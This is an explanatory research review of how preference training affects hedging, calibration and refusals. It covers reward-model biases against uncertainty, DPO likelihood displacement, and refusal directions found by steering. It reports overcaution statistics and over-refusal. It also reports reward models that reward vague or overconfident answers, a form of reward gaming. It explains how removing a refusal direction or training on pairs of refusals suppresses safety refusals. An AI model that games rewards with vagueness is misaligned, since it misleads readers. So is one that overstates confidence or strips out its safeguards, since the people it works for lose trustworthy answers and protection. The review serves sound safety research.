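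In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people decided whether to rely on a reply to a hard trivia question or look the answer up. They relied on replies that opened confidently nearly 90% of the time and on plain replies about equally often, but when a reply opened with uncertainty, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. So when a model drops "I'm not sure" from a shaky answer, it has much the same effect on readers as claiming to be sure.

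Other participants played 50 rounds with feedback. In one version, five of the early replies were wrong but confidently worded. These players made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds, even though the replies' confidence by then matched their accuracy. In another version, five early replies were right but needlessly hedged, and players recovered to 98%. The groups were small and the questions were all about capital cities. If the result holds more widely, readers forgive over-caution more easily than overconfidence, but a rater who sees one pair at a time can't take that into account.

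People may also stop penalizing hedges when they can check the facts. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people used a reference answer to mark answers as right or wrong. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on the same answers with uncertain wording. The annotators in the older datasets chose the better text, generally without an answer key. The two results are compatible if people rely on tone when they have little other evidence.

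### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the older OpenAssistant model and the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. They compared two phrasings of the same answer, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When they hedged the right answer and left the wrong one plain, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the four newer ones. The OpenAssistant model was often close to guessing anyway, so it had less accuracy to lose.

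A hedged right answer might still deserve a lower score than a plain one if the reward model can identify the right answer, and a higher score if it can't. Fein and colleagues therefore split the questions by whether each reward model ranked the right answer first. The table shows how often four of the models scored the right answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, on exam questions from 57 subjects. The last two columns show the same rates after a correction.

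| Reward model | Knew the answer | Did not know | Knew, corrected | Did not know, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7% | 98.6% | 65.4% | 33.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8% | 98.7% | 69.6% | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5% | 95.4% | 62.7% | 41.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95.8% | 82.3% | 75.1% | 40.6% |

The three Skywork models penalized the hedge almost every time, whether or not they could identify the correct answer. To correct this, the researchers averaged each model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as a direction, and subtracted the component along that direction from new activations. This removed nearly all of the average penalty, and accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models stayed at 70.1%. It also revealed a difference of 20 to 35 points between questions where the models could identify the correct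 answer and questions where they could not. The models already contained information about whether a hedge was warranted, but the general penalty on hedging had masked it. The researchers did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would carry over.

One result suggests that training on ordinary preference data can sometimes teach a model to distinguish needless from warranted caution. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong answers, the uncorrected AllenAI model favored the plain version 84.6% of the time on questions it could answer and only 23.5% of the time on those it could not. It was much less selective on the other three datasets.

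### Rewarding low confidence on bad answers

The same problem affects confidence stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to paired good and bad answers from a public test of reward models. When two copies of an answer differed only in that number, the reward models favored the copy with 7 to 10 over the copy with 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. The models also picked the bad answer much more often when it had the high number and the good answer had the low one.

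They then tried two corrections to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It begins by turning every pair into four items: the good answer with high and with low confidence, and the bad answer with high and with low confidence. An existing reward model then trains further on these items to minimize

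$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{good, high}} - r_{\text{good, low}}\big) - \log\sigma\big(r_{\text{bad, low}} - r_{\text{bad, high}}\big).$$

The first term rewards confidence in good answers and the second rewards doubt about bad ones. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual with the new scores.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

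$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 if it stated 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1, so the model now gets a higher reward for admitting doubt about a poor answer.

Both methods work without a set of known correct answers. They use the raters' or the reward model's opinion of an answer as a proxy for whether it is right, so a persuasive but false answer still earns extra reward for being stated confidently.

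Leng and colleagues tested the methods on two small models. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B answering without showing its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary PPO | Error, ordinary PPO | Error, PPO-M | Error, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 76% | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
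| SciQ (science exams) | 91% | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47% | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Accuracy rose or fell by no more than two points, and scores for general conversation hardly changed. The corrections helped least on the mathematics problems, where the model was most overconfident. It got nearly nine in ten of them wrong and still rated its answers as almost certain to be right.

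Lower calibration error also doesn't mean that a model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut calibration error by nearly three quarters, but the chance that a random right answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one stayed at about 58%. The model's stated confidence had fallen for right and wrong answers alike. On the other three tests, that probability rose in some cases and fell in others.

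### When a language model is the judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model choose between answers instead. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedges affect such judges. Each judge marked a model's reply right or wrong, given the question and a reference answer. The table covers 844 replies from GPT‑4 that people had marked as right.

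| Judge | Marked right, plain wording | Marked right, uncertain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT‑3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT‑4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT‑4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Although GPT‑4o could see the reference answer, it rejected about a fifth of the right answers it had previously accepted. GPT‑4 Turbo was an exception and became slightly more lenient. Current judges may do better, since all five judges date from 2024 or earlier and the larger ones were mostly steadier.

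Judges that supply preferences for training usually have no reference answer. Without one, Llama 3 70B favored a stronger GPT model's answers over a weaker one's in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added uncertain wording to the stronger model's answers, that figure fell to 22.8%. The same judge had barely reacted to hedges when it had a reference answer. If it labeled these pairs for preference optimization, it would reject the stronger model's answers in 77% of them, and training would make both the wording and the content of those answers less likely.

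However, model judges do not always penalize hedging. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, includes an audit of judges that scored answers against a rubric. Of 192 replies that amounted to refusals, 9.4% scored at least 2.0, although they should have scored 1.5 or less. Longer non-answers scored higher than short ones, and their padding included phrases like "There may be cases where...". A judge can therefore give credit to a long, hedged reply that doesn't answer the question, even though it can also mark down a correct answer for a short, honest hedge.

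### Vague answers avoid the penalty

A model can also avoid being wrong by saying very little. "The dose depends on several factors" is hard to refute and contains no phrase that a reward model would treat as doubt. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models reward such vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Because rewriting changes other things too, they then rewrote each altered answer to undo the exaggeration and compared the two rewrites with each other. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

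Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for both vagueness and jargon. They tended to choose the vague answer where people chose the specific one. Across all five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while the reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

Together with the penalty on hedges, this encourages a language model to replace "probably 1892, but I'm not sure" with "the bridge dates from the town's period of growth". The second answer sounds more confident but gives the reader less information, and a developer who counts hedges would record it as an improvement.

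Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias with counterfactual training data. For vagueness, for example, they took existing preference pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT‑4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague. They then trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer over the vague rewrite. After this training, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average and by 22.8 points for vagueness. It rose by about four points for flattery and five for list formatting, because the original models had not overvalued either and the new data overcorrected them.

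The method suits vagueness because a vague answer is rarely the better one. If it were applied unchanged to hedges, every new hedge would appear in the rejected answer, which would teach the blanket rule against hedging that Fein and colleagues found. The four-way data of Leng and colleagues avoid this because low confidence is preferred whenever the answer is bad.

### Pressure to be brief

Caveats and corrections make answers longer, so a length penalty in training discourages them even if nobody objects to their content. Developers have good reasons to use one. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without a length penalty, answers grew rapidly as the model exploited a reward that favored long responses.

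*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard form of the length penalty for tasks with a known answer. A right answer earns $1 - \gamma \times \text{length}$, where $\gamma$ is a small number, and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.001 per token (a word or part of a word) and a caveat takes 20 tokens. The caveat lowers the reward by 0.02 if the answer is right and by nothing if it is wrong. The expected reduction is 0.019 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and 0.010 for one with a 50% chance. The penalty is smaller for less certain answers, as it should be, but no caveat ever raises the reward, so a model that maximizes it will drop them all. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty on every token may also lead a model to stop early instead of solving the problem.

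Reward models can accidentally create a similar pressure. Older ones favored long answers, and developers curated their training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues had a model expand right answers to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477, then compared them with wrong answers of ordinary length. The AllenAI reward model scored the right answer higher 81% of the time when it was concise, but only 56% when it was long. For the old OpenAssistant model, the rate rose from 50% to 84%. A caveat would add far less length, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in ordinary answers.

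Some developers penalize hedges directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training an image-captioning model that could get a high score from the judge by hedging most of its claims. The researchers allowed one to three uncertain phrases in a typical caption and reduced the reward for any beyond that. The allowance grows with the caption's length but not with the difficulty of the image, so a caption for a blurry photograph is allowed no more hedges than an equally long caption for a sharp one.

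A model asked to be brief may leave out a needed correction. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satire and misinformation, with system prompts that were either neutral or asked for brevity. When asked for brevity, 11 of the models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. One question was which country would send elite units to guard French institutions if a certain party won the elections. A model can seem to answer by just naming a country, but it needs at least a sentence to reject the premise. Le Jeune and colleagues changed only the instructions, so the experiment doesn't establish that a model trained to be concise would make the same mistakes, but it does give developers a reason to test for them.

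A developer can offset this pressure by rewarding specific caveats. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which each question has its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. Critical facts and safety checks have a weight of 5, while helpful style has a weight of 1 or 2. A rubric for a question about a child's medicine could give full weight to the warning that the dose depends on body weight and no weight to "I am not a doctor". This separates informative caveats from filler if the rubric's writer knows which caveats the question needs.

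## How an update on one kind of prompt changes answers to others

Even if every rater chose well, training could weaken warranted caution on prompts that no rater saw. A language model computes all its answers with the same weights, so an adjustment that makes it less likely to refuse a question about killing a Python process also changes, at least slightly, how likely it is to refuse other prompts. The size and direction of these side effects depend on the training algorithm and on which prompts the model processes similarly.

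### A loss that depends only on a gap

Much of the research on such side effects concerns DPO. In full, the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w-m_l)\big)\big],\qquad m_w=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)},\qquad m_l=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

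Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training has weights $\theta$ and gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. As before, $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ since training began, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model. The constant $\beta$ scales the gap between $m_w$ and $m_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data.

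The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose a model starts by giving the preferred answer 60% of the time, the rejected answer 30% and something else 10%. The table shows two ways training might change these probabilities, with the loss for $\beta = 0.5$.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Ratio of preferred to rejected | Loss |
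|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer gains | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.41 |
| Preferred answer loses | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 8 | 0.41 |

In the bottom row, the probability of the preferred answer has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40, but that of the rejected answer has fallen by a larger factor, from 0.30 to 0.05. The ratio has risen from 2 to 8, as in the row above, so the loss is the same. The probability of all other answers has risen from 0.10 to 0.55, and the loss doesn't depend on what those answers are. If the pair consists of a brief refusal and a preachy one, the other answers include doing what the user asked.

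Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down. The push is proportional to $\beta$ times a weight, which starts at 1/2 and shrinks as the gap widens. In the example, the weight is 1/3 when the ratio reaches 8. The weight never reaches zero, so training on a fixed set of pairs keeps pushing down rejected answers that the model has almost stopped giving.

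### Training to refuse and refusing less

The case in the bottom row occurs in practice. The preferred answers can become less likely even as the loss falls, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the probability goes to answers about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

To find out how little it takes, the researchers trained models on a single prompt, where the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained each model briefly to give the preferred word, then ran DPO, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in each run, averaged across runs.

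| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

When the preferred and rejected words were opposites, the lost probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, which is harmless. When they were close in meaning, some of it went to words that mean the opposite, so a model trained to say "No" instead of "Never" began to say "Yes".

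The explanation lies in how a model picks its next word. It computes an internal vector and compares it with a stored vector for each word, and words whose vectors point the same way get high scores. A DPO step moves the internal vector along the difference between the preferred word's vector and the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors had only two components, with "No" at (1, 0.5), "Never" at (1, −0.5) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 1), because the negative meaning they share has cancelled out. Moving one unit in that direction raises the score of "No" by 0.5 and the score of "Yes" by 1, so the odds of "Yes" against "No" go up by 65%. (Training also adjusts the stored vectors, which this example leaves out.)

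For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two answers in a pair look to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Write $H^+$ for the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ for the same sum over the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

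where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of $H^+$. A higher score means more similar answers, and the theory predicts more displacement. The researchers checked this by ranking the pairs in public preference datasets and training models separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the scores in a set, the more the preferred answers fell. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred answers became more likely, as they should. Counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the outcome.

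In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. Training against over-caution could easily produce such pairs, since the preferred answer may be nearly the same text with a disclaimer removed. The theory suggests these pairs are prone to displacement, but Razin and colleagues did not test them.

One experiment tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe prompts, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public collection, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. Otherwise, a general reward model chose between the two. Each model was then trained with DPO on its own pairs.

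Llama's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts kept out of training. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a deliberate trade of safety for helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Most of the training therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and the probability moved to answers that complied. Refusal rates also fell when the model was trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals.

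When the researchers kept only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

This experiment tests the optimizer. The models did not train on safe prompts, so the result doesn't show how learning to answer harmless requests affects a model's responses to harmful ones. The experiment is closer to another common aim, making refusals less preachy. A developer with that aim would also collect pairs of two refusals and prefer the shorter or kinder one, hoping to change only the wording, but could end up with a model that complies.

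Later papers still treat displacement as a problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on how DPO tends to push the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer toward zero, and proposes losses that resist this. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an added term that supports the preferred answer largely suppressed the fall in probability, but the experiments do not show whether the probabilities would have fallen without it.

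The gap between preferred and rejected answers can also widen without changing the model's behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one attempt, the model separated preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly in training, yet it refused none of the 16 held-out harmful prompts. A falling DPO loss can therefore accompany more refusals, fewer refusals or no change, and a developer has to generate answers to find out which.

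### Why similar prompts change together

Displacement concerns the prompts in the training data. To see what happens on other prompts, one can work out the effect of a single training step. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, do this with a formula that applies to several training methods. If a model takes one small step on prompt $x$, its answers to another prompt $x'$ change by

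$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\; \mathcal{K}(x', x)\; \mathcal{G}(x).$$

The step size is $\eta$. The term $\mathcal{G}$ is the difference between the model's current prediction for $x$ and the target in the training example, so it sets the strength and direction of the update. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far the outputs for the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. When it is large, the effect of the update on $x$ carries over to $x'$, and when it is near zero, the predictions for $x'$ barely change. $\mathcal{A}$ only keeps the probabilities for $x'$ adding up to one. The approximation is first-order, so it leaves out effects proportional to $\eta^2$, which are tiny when the step is small.

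Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After a training step on an image of a 4, the network is more likely to answer "4" for other images of a 4 and for images of a 9, which look similar. The step hardly changes its answers for images that look nothing like a 4. The effect depends on similarity as the network computes it, which may not match similarity as a person sees it.

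Now let $x$ be a safe request that looks harmful and $x'$ a truly harmful one. Three directions in the space of weights matter:

- $u_H$, which makes a refusal of the harmful request more likely
- $u_R$, which makes a refusal of the safe request more likely
- $u_A$, which makes a helpful answer to the safe request more likely

Safety training moves the weights along $u_H$, which shifts the safe request toward refusal by an amount proportional to $u_H\cdot u_R - u_H\cdot u_A$. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured these directions in Llama 2 7B and found that $u_H$ is more similar to $u_R$ than to $u_A$. They proved that under this kind of imbalance, a small enough step toward refusing harmful requests also makes the model more inclined to refuse safe ones that resemble them.

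Training against false refusals reverses the roles. A DPO step that prefers the helpful answer to the refusal moves the weights along $u_A - u_R$. The log-probability of refusing the harmful request then changes in proportion to

$$u_H\cdot(u_A - u_R) = -\,(u_H\cdot u_R - u_H\cdot u_A).$$

If teaching a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse safe ones, then using DPO to teach it to stop refusing safe requests should also make it refuse fewer harmful ones. The effect should be strongest on harmful requests that the model processes most similarly to the training prompts. For example, training it to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" should affect its answer to "How do I kill a person?" more than its response to a request for a poem about autumn, because the two questions share most of their wording.

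The prediction assumes that the vectors have comparable lengths, which pointing in similar directions doesn't guarantee. It also covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of prompts on one another stays fairly stable during training, which they checked on the digits and on small language models. Consistent with this, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that the similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts stayed high throughout safety training. The inequality doesn't determine the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers alone, because that effect depends only on $u_H\cdot u_A$, which could be positive or negative.

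The practical effect depends on how much of the change carries over. Suppose training cuts refusals of safe requests from 30% to 10%. This lowers the log-odds of refusing, the logarithm of refusals divided by non-refusals, by 1.35. The table shows what happens to harmful requests if a given share of that shift reaches them. (All the figures are invented.)

| Share of the shift that carries over | Refusal rate on clearly harmful requests, 95% before | Refusal rate on borderline harmful requests, 60% before |
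|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 28% |
| 80% | 87% | 34% |
| 40% | 92% | 47% |
| 10% | 94% | 57% |

At a share of 100% the result is a threshold shift, while at 0% discrimination would improve with no loss of warranted refusals. Real training presumably falls somewhere in between. As in the two-curve model, the change is much easier to see on borderline requests than on blatant ones.

The same reasoning applies to hedges. In a language model, $\mathcal{K}$ depends on the answers as well as the prompts. When Ren and Sutherland trained models on different kinds of answers, those written by ChatGPT all behaved as if they were very similar, even when their meanings had little in common. A stock disclaimer has the same words wherever it appears, so making it less likely after a question about leap years may also make it less likely after a question about a child's medicine. This is a conjecture, because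 Ren and Sutherland's experiments did not single out hedges. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does report that DPO updates from one pair changed the probability of related answers in others.

### Pushing down an answer that is already rare

The formula gives a second reason why preferred answers can lose probability in DPO. Suppose a model chooses among four answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the leading answer gains most. After one large step (with $\eta = 1$), the probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The two middle answers have become less likely even though their scores rose.

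Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is worst when the rejected answer is already unlikely. They observed it in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Over eight rounds of DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely except the one formed by taking the model's top choice at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. That answer reflects what the model was already likely to write, so it may not be a good one.

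The effect on caution therefore depends on where the model starts. If it nearly always refuses a certain kind of harmful request, the squeezed probability should go to refusals, which would help preserve them. If compliance is already its most likely response, squeezing would strengthen compliance. Successful training against false refusals can also cause this squeezing, because DPO continues to push down the refusals in a fixed dataset even after the model has almost stopped refusing the safe training prompts.

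Training on answers that the model itself has recently written reduces squeezing, because such answers are rarely improbable. But Razin and colleagues still saw refusals collapse when they used answers written by the models themselves. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis beyond DPO to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and describes a related form of displacement there.

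### What holds warranted refusals in place

One of the two main ways developers counteract the spread is to penalize the model for moving away from the starting model. The standard penalty, as Rafailov and colleagues write it, averages the distance between the two models over the training prompts. If all of these prompts are safe, the penalty does not measure changes in answers to harmful requests. It still helps indirectly by limiting how far the weights move, but it also limits the wanted change on safe prompts.

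The penalty can preserve a behavior more effectively if developers apply it to prompts where the model already behaves that way. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does this for the opposite goal, teaching a model to refuse harmful political requests without refusing harmless ones. The model learns to refuse from examples on harmful prompts, while a penalty keeps it close to a frozen copy of the original on benign prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) also penalizes drift on benign instructions, and adds constraints that keep refusals likely on unsafe prompts and unlikely on every safe one. A developer trying to remove over-caution could instead penalize drift on harmful prompts that the model already refuses.

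*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studies a harsher case, in which someone fine-tunes a model on harmful code. Its method penalizes the model for departing from its original behavior at the start of each answer. Making this penalty up to five times stronger did not consistently reduce harmful answers. Combining it with training on complete refusals worked better, because the penalty protects only the start of an answer.

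The other counterweight is to include examples of warranted refusal in the same data. The learning-dynamics formula implies that these examples should closely resemble the safe prompts, since only similar prompts influence one another much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this with the reverse case, in which Llama 2 was trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusals of benign requests rose sharply even when ordinary harmless instructions were mixed in. They stayed much lower when the harmless prompts were built from the same phrases as the harmful ones, and the model still became safer.

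Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a mixture of 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with helpful answers, and 100 harmless prompts that look harmful, also with helpful answers. After training, Llama 2 7B answered 66% of the hard safe prompts in OR-Bench, up from 26%. Its share of safe responses stayed at 96% on one set of harmful prompts and fell from 99.8% to 97.9% on another. Llama 2 13B answered 59% of the hard safe prompts, up from 20%, with no loss of safety on either set. Gemma 7B became safer and answered more of XSTest's safe questions, but slightly fewer of OR-Bench's hard safe prompts.

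So training can greatly reduce false refusals without losing many warranted ones, at least in these older models and on mostly blatant harmful prompts. Comparing each model before and after training doesn't show how much the 200 refusals contributed to this result. The models were also trained with ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't directly train against refusals as DPO does.

The more alike safe and harmful requests are to a model, the harder training has to push to keep it refusing the harmful ones. In the invented example, the log-odds of refusing safe requests should fall by 1.35 and those for harmful requests should not change. If 40% of every push on either kind of request carries over to the other, training has to push refusals of safe requests down by 1.61 and refusals of harmful requests up by 0.64. If 80% carries over, it has to push down by 3.75 and up by 3.0, and most of that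 pushing only cancels side effects. At 100%, no mixture of examples can work, because whatever moves one kind of request moves the other equally. The model can learn to treat them differently only if its internal processing already differs between them or if training can create such a difference.

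## Whether refusals and expressions of uncertainty share internal representations

Refusals and statements of uncertainty may share some of a model's internal processing, as safe and harmful requests may. If one mechanism controlled both, a developer would find it hard to reduce one without reducing the other. Researchers can look for such a mechanism in models with public weights, where they can inspect every number the model computes as it answers.

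### What a direction is

A language model processes text in a few dozen layers. At each layer it represents every token by a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. To find a direction for refusal, researchers use the method that Fein and colleagues applied to hedges in reward models. They subtract the average activations for prompts the model should answer from the average for prompts that call for refusal:

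$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{refuse}} - \bar{x}_{\text{answer}}$$

Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to single prompts, so $r$ should mostly reflect what the first group has in common. It also picks up any other difference between the groups, such as topic or writing style. (These directions lie in the space of activations, whereas $u_H$, $u_R$ and $u_A$ were directions in the space of weights.)

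Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is far more than chance would produce, but it is still a small overlap. Removing the part of one direction that lies along the other leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its original length, where $c$ is the cosine. That is 98% at 0.2, 87% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.8.

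A cosine doesn't show whether the model uses a direction. Researchers test this by strengthening or weakening the direction while the model runs, which is called steering, or by removing it, and seeing how the answers change. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. They studied only safety refusals, so "I don't know" answers could still depend on something else.

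### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis for 11 sets of prompts. Six concern safety and content policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four come from CoCoNot and contain unsupported, humanizing, incomplete and indeterminate requests. The last, from XSTest, concerns false refusals. For each set, the researchers computed a direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 safe ones.

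On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of prompts within one category had an average similarity of about 0.97 or higher, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Crime and hate speech | 0.92 |
| Unsupported and indeterminate requests | 0.80 |
| Professional advice and indeterminate requests | 0.67 |
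| General safety and unsupported requests | 0.30 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |

The directions form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model cannot carry out or that lack a clear answer. The XSTest direction falls in the safety cluster. This may be weak evidence about false refusals, because the researchers appear to have computed that direction by comparing XSTest's harmful questions with its safe ones.

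Some of the overlap between the clusters may come from mixing datasets. The general safety set and the XSTest set each took both kinds of prompt from a single dataset, and their cosines with the four CoCoNot directions in the other cluster range from −0.06 to 0.31. The other five safety sets, like the four CoCoNot sets, took their safe prompts from a different dataset than their other prompts, and their cosines with the CoCoNot directions range from 0.33 to 0.72. A difference in style between datasets would push these nine directions the same way.

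The 11 directions looked much more alike when used for steering. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering along any of the directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the safe ones. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and hardly any on Qwen. Strengthening a refusal direction therefore increases both warranted and false refusals, as lowering the threshold for refusal would.

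However, strong steering hides differences between directions, because the model refuses nearly all prompts, whether harmful or safe. At a moderate strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse more than 90% of the harmful prompts. The safety-cluster directions also made it refuse 56% to 82% of the safe prompts, compared with 38% to 40% for the other cluster.

The direction also affected the reason the model gave for refusing. Asked how to steal from an old lady, a model steered along the "incomplete" direction replied that it didn't understand the question. Gemma, steered along the "humanizing" direction, cited its limits as a machine every time it refused. The other two models more often gave safety reasons.

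Joad and colleagues then removed a single direction derived from safety prompts. The table shows how many prompts each model still refused. Gemma had refused all of them before the removal, but the starting refusal rates of the other two models are unknown.

| Prompts | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Safety requests from CoCoNot | 15% | 43% | 17% |
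| Unsupported requests | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Indeterminate requests | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Humanizing requests | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% | 11% | 15% |

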